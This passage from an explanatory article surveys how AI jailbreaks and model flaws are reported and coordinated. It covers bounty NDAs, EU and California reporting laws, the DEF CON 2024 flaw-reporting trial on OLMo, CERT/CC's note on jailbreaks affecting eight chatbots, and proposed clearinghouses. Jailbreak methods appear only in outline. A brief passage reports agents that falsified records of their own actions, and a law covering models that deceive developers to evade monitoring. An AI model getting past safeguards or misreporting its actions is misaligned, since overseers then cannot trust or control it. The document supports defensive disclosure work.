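Gleave and Barton-Cooper also tried Google's built-in reporting tools. A user can mark a reply as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and cannot find out what happened to the report. On a second form, for illegal content, Google says it may take no action. Both forms concern a particular reply, so neither has a place to explain a method that works on hundreds of requests.

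### Reports without an answer

Researchers who report a flaw to a company's safety address may not get a personal reply. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025 and received only an automated response. He had attached screenshots of several dangerous replies, including partly redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on making a chemical weapon. This is one researcher's account, and it doesn't show whether anyone at xAI read the report or changed the safeguards. If xAI did act, it didn't tell Barton-Cooper, who was best placed to test the fix.

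A similar complaint about Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account on a Greek news site, relays a researcher's claim that Anthropic marked two jailbreaks he had reported as "resolved". He says he later found that one still worked on Claude with the same prompts, and that the company did not reply when he told it. If he is right, Anthropic either closed the report too early or undid the fix in a later release.

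Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that companies may also have a legal reason to stay silent, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone who sues them for negligence. They cite legal scholars for this general concern but have no evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which an understaffed safety team could also explain.

### Open and confidential jailbreak programmes

Anthropic runs two jailbreak programmes with almost opposite terms. It opened the one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 in July 2026, when it published its draft severity scale. According to Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other affected companies. The programme paid nothing when he described it in August.

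The other programme concerns biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Researchers apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful questions and free access to a model with its current classifiers, and grades the answers using an internal scheme. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without permission. Anthropic may publish what they submit.

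OpenAI's biological bounty works in much the same way. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that OpenAI made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and that researchers must apply and sign an NDA. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial results. Anthropic's top reward has also risen. It was $15,000 in the company's first bounty of this kind and $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and is now $35,000.

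Gleave and Barton-Cooper think Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of outside pressure rather than any difference in risk. After the suspension of Fable 5, the company needed a credible way to receive reports. The timing fits their explanation, but cyber and biological risks also differ. A software maker can patch a vulnerability that a jailbreak exposes, but there is no comparable fix for the human body once a model has explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

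### The dispute over confidentiality agreements

The main argument for an NDA is that a jailbreak published before the company fixes it gives everyone access to what the safeguards were supposed to block. Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept this. Secrecy can also be reasonable after the fix, because attackers might get past the new filter with a variation of the prompt or use the old prompt on another company's model. The test questions also need protection, since a list of the questions that worry experts most could guide an attacker.

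These reasons support secrecy about prompts, outputs and test questions, but they are much weaker reasons to hide for years that a safeguard failed. Under the current agreements, a researcher can't freely tell a government about a serious weakness or publicly challenge a low grade, and it is unclear whether they may tell another affected company about the weakness. Some people refuse to sign. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote Moussouris, who asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They say many publish their jailbreaks on X instead, which is the outcome NDAs are meant to prevent.

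Anthropic takes a different approach to the many flaws its models find in other people's software, and sets deadlines for publishing them. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that bugs no longer stay secret for months, because when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

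Anthropic applies these deadlines only to flaws it discovers itself, and its other policies cover reports about its own systems. The difference is partly justified, because software users can often protect themselves once they know about a flaw, while the public can do little about a biological jailbreak. But Anthropic's point about rediscovery applies to jailbreaks too. If attackers are likely to find the same technique, an agreement without an end date mostly keeps it from other companies and the public.

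Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a narrower NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and could report them to governments and other affected companies. The narrower NDA would preserve most of the safety benefit.

Even biological findings can become public in this form. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, recently tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The updated model refused every request in that test, even with classifiers off. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

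The weakness was therefore in the model, and OpenAI fixed it even though the classifiers were guarding against it. SecureBio published the result on 2 December, about two weeks after the release, without revealing a usable method. Unlike most outside researchers, SecureBio had invited access and direct contact with OpenAI.

### What the law requires

Company policies are voluntary, but three recent laws require some reports to public authorities. Two of these laws don't cover a weakness that nobody has exploited, and the third covers one only in an unusual situation.

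| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Does it cover an unexploited weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | An attacker is exploiting a vulnerability, or a severe incident affects the product's security | First warning within 24 hours | No, though makers may report one voluntarily |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and later of high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death or major damage to property | "Without undue delay" for models; usually 15 days for high-risk systems | No |
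| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe |

The reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026. After the first warning, a maker must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. It must also inform affected users. The reporting duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability. The Act's preamble says flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. EchoLeak would probably not have triggered the duty, since researchers found it and Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

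The Act has no separate category for AI models, so it applies to them mainly through products. An AI app on a phone is a digital product, and the model behind it probably counts as part of that product if the app can't work without it. A chatbot that people use only through a website is likely to fall outside the Act. Weights that a company supplies commercially as a separate component might count as software, but the text doesn't settle this. The Act exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

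In a covered product, a prompt injection that steals a user's files fits the Act's idea of a vulnerability well, but a jailbreak fits less well because it may leave the product and its data unharmed.

Under the EU AI Act, reporting depends on harm instead. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to report such incidents since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

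A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems, and the first now take effect in December 2027. A jailbreak that causes no harm is not a serious incident, either for these systems or for models with systemic risk. But providers of models with systemic risk must also test them against attacks and reduce the dangers they find, so they may have to fix a weakness that they don't have to report as an incident.

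California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require harm: injury or death after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

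The agents that attacked Hugging Face may come close to this fourth kind. METR found that some had falsified records of their own actions, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill rather than deception. But these were small, obvious trials, and it is debatable whether they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An ordinary jailbreak does not qualify because the user, not the model, does the deceiving.

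SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but not every finding qualifies. If a researcher finds a universal biological jailbreak under an NDA and nobody has used it, none of the three laws requires the company to report it as an incident, and the researcher needs the company's consent to tell anyone else.

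## A trial of model flaw reports at DEF CON in 2024

Company programmes and reporting laws also leave out many failures that involve no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents containing case law that a chatbot had invented. The filings harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although nobody had exploited a vulnerability.

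*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a reporting process that would cover such failures. In August 2024, McGregor's team and others tested parts of it at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The prize for the best single report went to one about invented law.

### Why one bad output does not establish a flaw

Cattell and colleagues use "flaw" more narrowly than most researchers do, to mean unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The intent is what the developer built the model to do and how well it should do it. The scope is the model's boundaries, including its known limitations.

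One wrong answer seldom meets this definition, because developers and users expect a model to make some mistakes. If a user reports one spam email that got past a filter, the vendor gains little more than an extra training example. Even thousands of missed emails may not call for any change beyond routine retraining. A report of an easy way to get any spam past the filter is much more valuable. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024), an earlier version of the proposal, gives the example of a method that someone posted on a bulletin board in 2003, which worked without changing the content of the spam.

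Single examples can also mislead because the reporter chooses them. Suppose a developer correctly claims that its model refuses 95% of abusive requests about any group of people. A tester tries 20 requests about each of 50 groups. By chance, the model will refuse 85% or fewer of the requests about roughly four of the groups. A report on only those four would seem to disprove the developer's claim, even though the claim is true.

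Some outputs are so harmful that the developer wants none at all, and a single one is enough to show a flaw. Cattell and colleagues propose deciding case by case where a failure falls between these extremes.

### The four parts of the proposal

Developers publish a model card with a model to describe its uses, performance and limits. Cattell and colleagues want it to cover the whole system, including any filters, and to state the intent precisely enough for outsiders to check. For example, the maker of a malware detector could state that it wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand and misses one malicious file in ten. A customer who measures much worse rates has found a flaw. The card should also list problems the vendor cannot or will not fix in the next year, so people don't keep reporting them.

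This gives vendors a reason to promise little. Cattell and colleagues contrast the detailed card for Meta's Llama 2 with one from the French company Mistral, which they consider too sparse for their process. The CVE Program's 2024 rule on products that "explicitly" claim to detect a pattern had the same drawback.

Letting the scope change partly solves this problem. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its card does not mention, that use becomes part of the scope, and researchers can report flaws in it. Cattell and colleagues suggest reviewing common uses every three or six months but do not say how many people are enough.

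The vendor would still judge each report first, but a reporter who disagreed could appeal to an independent panel. The panel would matter most in disputes about statistics, where a vendor may have confidential data showing that the reporter's examples are unrepresentative. The panel could examine that data without making it public.

Automated verification would let the vendor confirm a report quickly. The reporter would submit the inputs and unwanted outputs in a standard format, and software would rerun the inputs. The vendor would keep the examples to retest later versions, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

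Cattell admitted in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper did not discuss the drawbacks of the process, mostly because nobody had tested it.

### The target and the rules

AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran the trial as its second Generative Red Team, or GRT2. A red team attacks a system to find its faults. At the first event, in 2023, participants only had to find single examples of bad behaviour.

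The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and replies. Staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, formed a "vendor panel" and judged reports as a company would. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports.

The organisers wrote OLMo's model card to give participants plenty to attack. They said the model supported all common uses of a language model, made some claims that the model could not meet, and deliberately left out many details.

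A submission had to contain prompts, the model's replies and an argument that these contradicted the card or revealed a gap in it. AI Village's *Rubric* set out three criteria:

- **Significance:** whether the behaviour violates the card and calls for a change to the card or the model.
- **Consistency:** whether a published evaluation already covers the behaviour. Someone who contradicted an existing result needed stronger proof than someone who tested something new.
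- **Evidence:** whether the reporter chose the examples soundly, and whether the statistics support the claim.

The software recorded every prompt and reply at the event, so the panel could check whether a participant had left out the cases in which OLMo behaved well.

### How the panel judged the reports

The panel checked the simplest points first and gave a full review only to reports that passed those checks. It sent most submissions back at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known type of failure.

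The panel changed the rewards after half a day. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, it raised the bounty for reports that required a change to the card from $50 to $500, and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that violated the card. It then rejudged all earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Participants could produce single jailbreaks in large numbers, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. After that, a jailbreak had to show a more general failure to earn a bounty, which was the full $500. McGregor and colleagues still recommend a small reward for single examples, because it kept newcomers interested while they learned to build a stronger case.

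The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. They do not report how many submissions they accepted, but $7,400 covers at most 14 bounties at the higher rate of $500, so no more than 7% of the 200 reports can have earned that amount.

### An accepted report on invented laws

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for best single report. He describes his work in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He noticed that OLMo's model card did not cover whether the model was suitable for legal advice, and set out to show that it was not.

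He first tried to get OLMo to agree with common mistakes about the law. This often worked, but he had to read each reply closely to decide whether the model had gone wrong. He then asked about laws that did not exist. In one prompt, he posed as a lawyer and asked for a summary of an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada. OLMo gave a bill number and described the contents. Any summary of an invented law must be false, so there was little doubt about how to grade these replies.

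Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded. The panel liked the report but asked for 20 different prompts, so he added 12. More runs of the original eight would have measured their success rates more precisely, but the new prompts gave better evidence that OLMo invents the contents of fictitious laws in general.

The panel accepted the report, and Ai2 added to the card a warning that OLMo may give professional advice by accident and does not replace a qualified professional. The evidence was enough for that warning, but it would not have supported an estimate of how often OLMo misleads lawyers, because Shea-Blymyer had designed his questions to make the model fail.

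Despite the prize, the discovery was also not entirely new to Ai2. McGregor and colleagues report that other Ai2 documents, which participants did not see, already ruled out legal advice. The flaw report mainly exposed an omission in the card rather than an unknown danger in the model.

### A report that changed a number

Farley, in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, describes a report that led to a more exact correction. He found that OLMo refused fewer malicious requests when he altered their text in a simple way. The panel told him to quote the claim he was disputing and to compare the card's failure rate, X, with the rate he observed, Y:

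relative increase = (Y − X) / X.

Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each, then supplied more data at the panel's request. According to the revised card, such changes can reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%. The failure rate then roughly triples, from 10% to between 28% and 34%. A developer who builds on OLMo can use these figures to decide whether the product needs another filter.

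Farley earned $2,350 in all, from two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for his body of work.

It is less clear which part of the system caused the failures he found. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the event was using WildGuard more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request to OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the reply. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction. Participants did not know the system worked this way.

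According to McGregor and colleagues, many reports directly or indirectly reflected this arrangement. The failures in those reports are at least partly provider-level weaknesses, and a guaranteed refusal might have prevented them without any change to OLMo. The panel could have tested how much the arrangement contributed by running the same requests with a guaranteed refusal.

### Changing the model, the card or the evaluation

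A model card is only as reliable as the evaluations behind it. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, a post by one of the people who ran the first two events, points out that a report can reveal a fault in the model, its card or an evaluation, and sometimes in two of these.

| What the report shows | What should change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves worse than its developer intended | The model, with a warning on the card until then | OLMo answers more malicious requests after small changes to the text |
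| The card omits a dangerous use or limitation | The card | OLMo's original card did not warn against legal advice |
| The evaluation misses important cases or grades answers wrongly | The evaluation, and any claim on the card that depends on it | A copyright test asks for song lyrics in only one way |

The copyright example comes from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that Ai2 used to support its claims about OLMo. Many of its copyright questions request the lyrics of a named song. AI Village suggested giving the model the first two verses instead and checking whether it continues correctly. A model that refuses every direct request but still completes the song would get a perfect score on the existing questions, and users would wrongly conclude that it does not reproduce lyrics.

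Someone who reports this gap has found a fault in the test. The model may be faulty too, but nobody can tell until someone runs the missing cases. If the model does well on them, only the evaluation needs to change. The faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified are the same kind of finding. Such findings don't fit in a CVE record, because the test is not a product that customers use.

Separating the outcomes also helps the reporter. A vendor that considers only changes to the model might reject Shea-Blymyer's report, because language models are known to invent facts. At DEF CON, a useful correction to the documentation was enough to earn a bounty.

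### What the trial could not test

The trial involved one open model and a vendor that wanted to receive reports. Participants could walk up to the panel's table and ask what was missing from a submission. McGregor and colleagues say the event would not have succeeded without this direct help. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the process would work with a company that sends only automatic replies.

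The trial also lasted only a few days, and the changes made during it were to the documentation. The organisers expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but they did not test whether a repair worked. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning about legal advice makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistakes. This seems optimistic, because a lawyer who uses a product built on OLMo may never see the model card.

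The trial did little or nothing to test some parts of the original proposal. According to its card, OLMo already supported all common uses, so the organisers had little opportunity to expand the card's scope. AI Village had promised that independent experts would hear disputes, but McGregor and colleagues describe no case that these experts decided. The organisers planned to publish all the data immediately after the event, so they did not have to agree an embargo. They consider the right timetable for disclosing model flaws an open question.

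The software recorded the evidence, but CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) notes that the judges reviewed the reports by hand through the weekend. On the second day they accepted only submissions in English because they had struggled to grade replies in Japanese and Korean. Most participants had concentrated on getting past the filters. A vendor taking reports from a broader public would receive more varied ones and need experts in more subjects. McGregor and colleagues advise vendors to prohibit any use for which they cannot judge flaw reports.

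### Attempts since 2024

In May 2025 the organisers announced a third Generative Red Team for DEF CON that August, this time to examine the evaluations. According to the announcement, AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, faulty evaluations at the 2024 event could have given false assurance about a model. The organisers promised bounties to people who showed that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong. They also admitted that vendors had found it difficult to use the earlier findings on a large scale.

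It is unclear whether the new trial took place as planned. In June 2026, AI Village's programme page still listed the trial as due to run online "in about a month" and gave no results.

Other public exercises have continued, but with different aims. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes an event in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI applications. IMDA ran the event to test the applications, not a system for reporting flaws.

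One of the DEF CON organisers concludes in a post that the 2024 process does not scale if each company handles its reports by hand. The organiser proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own evaluation. A vendor would choose the entries that apply to its model, and software would produce the card. Reporters could correct a shared evaluation once for every vendor that relies on it, but someone would have to maintain the list and decide which corrections to accept.

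## Who should coordinate a weakness shared by several providers?

The DEF CON trial involved one model and one willing vendor, but many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and each company can fix only its own. A patch to ordinary software protects the vendor's customers even if other vendors are slow to act. A jailbreak, however, mostly harms people other than the vendor's customers, and someone who wants forbidden help can switch to another chatbot that still gives it. One company's fix therefore achieves little until the others fix their models too, unless its model is much more capable than the rest.

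CERT/CC has long coordinated software fixes among many vendors and is the best placed existing body to do the same for AI, but a 2025 case showed that it can do little when the companies don't respond.

### CERT/CC's note on eight chatbots

On 25 April 2025 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, about jailbreaks that outside researchers had reported. Both disguised a forbidden request as part of another kind of conversation, such as fiction. The note lists eight chatbots affected by the first: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every affected chatbot, which CERT/CC took as a sign of "a systemic weakness".

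| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (for Copilot) | Not listed | – | – |

The note's section on solutions reports that "various affected vendors" gave statements and changed their services, but the note includes only DeepSeek's statement. Other companies may have replied privately, but a reader can't tell which chatbots still had the weakness in April.

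Microsoft's absence is also odd, because the company runs its own safeguards around the models in Copilot and could have repaired those safeguards only if it knew about the jailbreaks. Someone may have thought that telling OpenAI was enough, since Copilot used OpenAI's models.

The note's description lists DeepSeek among the affected services, but its status for the first jailbreak is given as "Not Affected". DeepSeek called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, and said the chatbot had hallucinated the system prompt it seemed to reveal. The company did not deny that the jailbreak worked.

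CERT/CC also publishes its notes in a machine-readable format, which can mark a vendor only as affected or not affected and generally doesn't identify specific products. In this note's file, DeepSeek is the only vendor with a status, and it is marked as not affected. A customer's security tool would therefore find eight chatbots in the text but a status for only one company in the data.

The note has no CVE identifier or severity score, according to CERT/CC's data record. It also gives no model versions, success rates or numbers of attempts. CERT/CC could ask the companies for a statement and publish whatever it received, but it couldn't make them reply, test a repair or disclose what they had changed. It also couldn't offer users a version to install.

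CERT/CC did at least accept the reports. It had already published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a note about a jailbreak of one company's product. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties, so a researcher can go through CERT/CC to get a report to companies that wouldn't accept it directly.

### A standard report

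In March 2025, while CERT/CC was still contacting vendors, 34 researchers and other experts proposed a more complete system in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the proposal, which starts with a standard form so that a researcher can describe a flaw once and send the same report to every company concerned.

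| Field | What the reporter enters | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The product and model that failed | Find the team responsible |
| Timestamps | When the failure occurred | Search the logs, and find out which version was running |
| Description and reproduction | What happened and how to make it happen again | Repeat the test |
| Policy violated | The rule or published policy that the behaviour breaks | Decide whether this is a flaw at all |
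| Tags | Labels such as the type of flaw and who may suffer harm | Decide which reports to handle first |
| Statistical measures | How often the bad output appears for relevant prompts | Distinguish a rare accident from a reliable attack |

The last field would have improved VU#667211 most, because each company can use a stated success rate to decide how many times to try a jailbreak before closing the report.

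The policy field is harder to fill in when a report goes to several companies. The same behaviour can be a flaw in one chatbot but not in another, because one company's rules may forbid an output that another's allow. The sender would have to write this field separately for each company.

### Legal protection for researchers

Companies' terms of service can prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a researcher who tests a jailbreak hundreds of times may break both rules. Longpre and Appel want each company to promise a safe harbour, meaning it will not take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke its rules for testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the protection should cover account bans. A ban can stop a project overnight, and a company can impose one without going to court.

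*HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, also supports stronger protection. HackerOne runs reporting programmes for companies, so it would gain from more reports, but it has long experience of what deters people from making them.

The proposal ties the protection to rules of conduct, such as not harming users and respecting their privacy. This partly addresses the concern that criminals could claim to be researchers, since someone who sold the output of a jailbreak would lose the protection.

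A safe harbour promise binds only the company that makes it, which is a more serious limit when several companies share a weakness. A researcher whose jailbreak works on eight chatbots would need eight promises, each with its own rules, and the strictest company could still sue or close the researcher's account. If a coordinator had agreements with all the companies, the researcher could test one chatbot and leave the other seven to the coordinator.

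The 2025 proposal includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. It would also set publication dates for sensitive flaws and consider requests for more time.

### FLARE-AI and the route into CERT/CC

Several of the same people then built a tool for the first part of this job, FLARE-AI, which they released on 1 July 2026. The website turns a reporter's answers into a standard file and suggests where to send it. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems let reporters stay anonymous, and only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or planned to.

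FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters first state whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the remaining questions. Reporters can download the file without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from a list.

The paper's example also shows a weakness of automatic routing. It is a report of the attack in which Carlini's team recovered part of OpenAI's models. It lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, and OpenAI and a general flaw database as the places to disclose the flaw. Google's interface had a similar leak, and the researchers told Google, but a router that relied on these entries would not have done so. The report also records that harm has already occurred, although the attack did little practical damage. The example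 is only an illustration, but it shows that an expert still needs to check the answers on a standard form.

CERT/CC could provide that check. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, which CERT/CC uses to communicate with reporters and vendors. Staff at CERT/CC and in the university's AI security team would review a report and contact the companies if it warranted action. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says they can also issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes. VU#667211 received a note but no CVE identifier, and the CVE Program's newer rule on imperfect detection makes an identifier unlikely for a similar jailbreak.

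FLARE-AI is still largely unproven. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called it a demo that delivered reports to only "a few organizations". They did not name the organisations or say how many reports were received. They estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw can currently take a researcher a day or more, but nobody has yet measured how much of that time FLARE-AI saves or whether it leads to faster repairs.

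### What the British guidance adds

The company receiving a report also needs to be ready to handle it. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) issued guidance on this, which AISI's page *From bugs to bypasses* introduces. They adapted the NCSC's existing advice on software disclosure to cover "safeguard bypasses", their term for attacks such as jailbreaks. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also drew on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

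The main recommendations in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* are that a company should define what counts as a successful bypass, find and fix the easy ones itself before inviting the public, and give each report an identifier so that people can track and reproduce it. According to the guidance, sorting reports can be expensive, and having a disclosure programme doesn't in itself make a model safe.

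This advice would improve individual programmes, but the two agencies left two questions for further research: how to handle jailbreaks and other attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. Later proposals address both.

### Sharing inside the Frontier Model Forum

The largest American developers already have a private arrangement for sharing vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all of the Forum's members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability, and its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under rules that protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

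Sharing through the Forum may be the fastest way to spread a repair, because companies can exchange working prompts and training data that they would never publish. But the Forum had only six members in June 2026, according to its director, Meserole (2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the eight companies whose chatbots appear in VU#667211, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok's maker were not members. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's progress update describes the exchange but gives no count of the jailbreaks shared or the repairs that followed. An outside researcher therefore cannot tell whether a report to one member reached the others.

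A newer proposal covers more companies but a different kind of information. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in August the Linux Foundation asked for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for organisations to report AI security incidents and near misses. The alliance behind the proposal had more than 120 members, but this is not the number of organisations using the channel.

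### A clearinghouse that grades and publishes

In August 2026, Gleave and Barton-Cooper proposed an independent clearinghouse with more responsibility than the Forum or CERT/CC has now. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, check who the reporters are, and grade each finding on a scale written with the developers' help. Outside specialists would check whether the dangerous outputs were correct. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

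After the embargo, the researcher could publish their findings and receive a reward. For each model, the clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found, how serious the jailbreaks were and how long the fixes took.

These figures would help customers, who now have little information except the companies' own claims. But counts of reported jailbreaks could mislead them, because a popular model attracts more testers and so may have more reports than a weaker rival that nobody tests. The time from notice to repair is a fairer comparison, provided that the clearinghouse tests each repair itself.

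| Coordinator | Who can report | Who receives the report | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Vendors that CERT/CC identifies | VU#667211 lists seven notified companies and one statement |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients that the reporter selects, if they have joined | A demo with a few active recipients at launch |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | Six members, and no count of jailbreaks in its progress update |
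| Proposed clearinghouse | Researchers who pass an identity check | All affected companies and relevant governments | None yet |

Using CERT/CC does not rule out a clearinghouse. CERT/CC already has contacts, a system for handling cases and experience with disputes between vendors. To do what Gleave and Barton-Cooper want, it would also need people who can test many models and judge, for example, whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous. AISI or CAISI could help with that.

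### One jailbreak from report to publication

An invented case shows what each stage would involve. A researcher who has tested only Model A finds that framing requests in a certain way makes it write malicious software. She sends a coordinator a standard report with her prompts, the dates and her success rate.

The coordinator tests four models, three that run on their companies' servers and one that anyone can download. The coordinator sends 40 harmful requests to each model, five times in plain form and five times with the jailbreak. People then check the outputs that the grader flags.

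| Model | Plain requests that succeeded | With the jailbreak | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 200 | 120 of 200 | The jailbreak defeats the safeguards |
| B | 0 of 200 | 24 of 200 | The jailbreak works, but less reliably |
| C | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | The coordinator could not reproduce it |
| D, with public weights | 130 of 200 | 140 of 200 | The model rarely refuses anyway |

"Not affected" would be too strong for Model C. Its true rate could be as high as about 1.5% if the attempts were independent, and possibly higher because repeated attempts at the same 40 requests are not fully independent. Chance could easily explain the small difference between Model D's 70%, which looks like the worst result, and the model's result on the plain requests. Model D's developer therefore needs to know that the model lacks effective safeguards, rather than that someone has found a way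 past them.

The tests finish on day 10, and all four developers receive a notice that day with a 45-day embargo. Model C's developer is included because a slight variation might work on that model too. In VU#667211, X received notice 33 days after the first group, which left it about a third as long to respond.

On day 18, the company behind Model A adds a classifier that blocks every reported prompt. The coordinator then tries 100 reworded versions, and 15 succeed. After a second change, three succeed. Without this retest, the company might have announced a complete fix after blocking only the original wording.

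Model B's company replies on day 41 and asks for 30 more days. The coordinator allows 14, because there is no sign that attackers know the method. If someone had already posted the method online, the coordinator should have published its warning immediately, because secrecy would no longer have protected anyone.

The notice appears on day 69, although Model B still has no fix. It names the four models, gives the test dates and results before and after each change, and describes the method only in general terms. The researcher gets credit and may speak about her work, but the full prompts stay private.

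A fixed disclosure date matters more as the number of companies grows. If each of eight companies independently has an 80% chance of finishing a repair within the embargo, the chance that all eight finish is about 17% (0.8^8). A coordinator that always waited for the last company would usually miss its date, and the other companies' customers would not hear about the weakness until the slowest company had finished.

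### Publishing when no full repair exists

The companies may never be able to fully fix a jailbreak. Computer Weekly reports that AISI got around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this took longer than before in some cases. The NCSC has also warned that developers can't eliminate prompt injection, according to CyberScoop.

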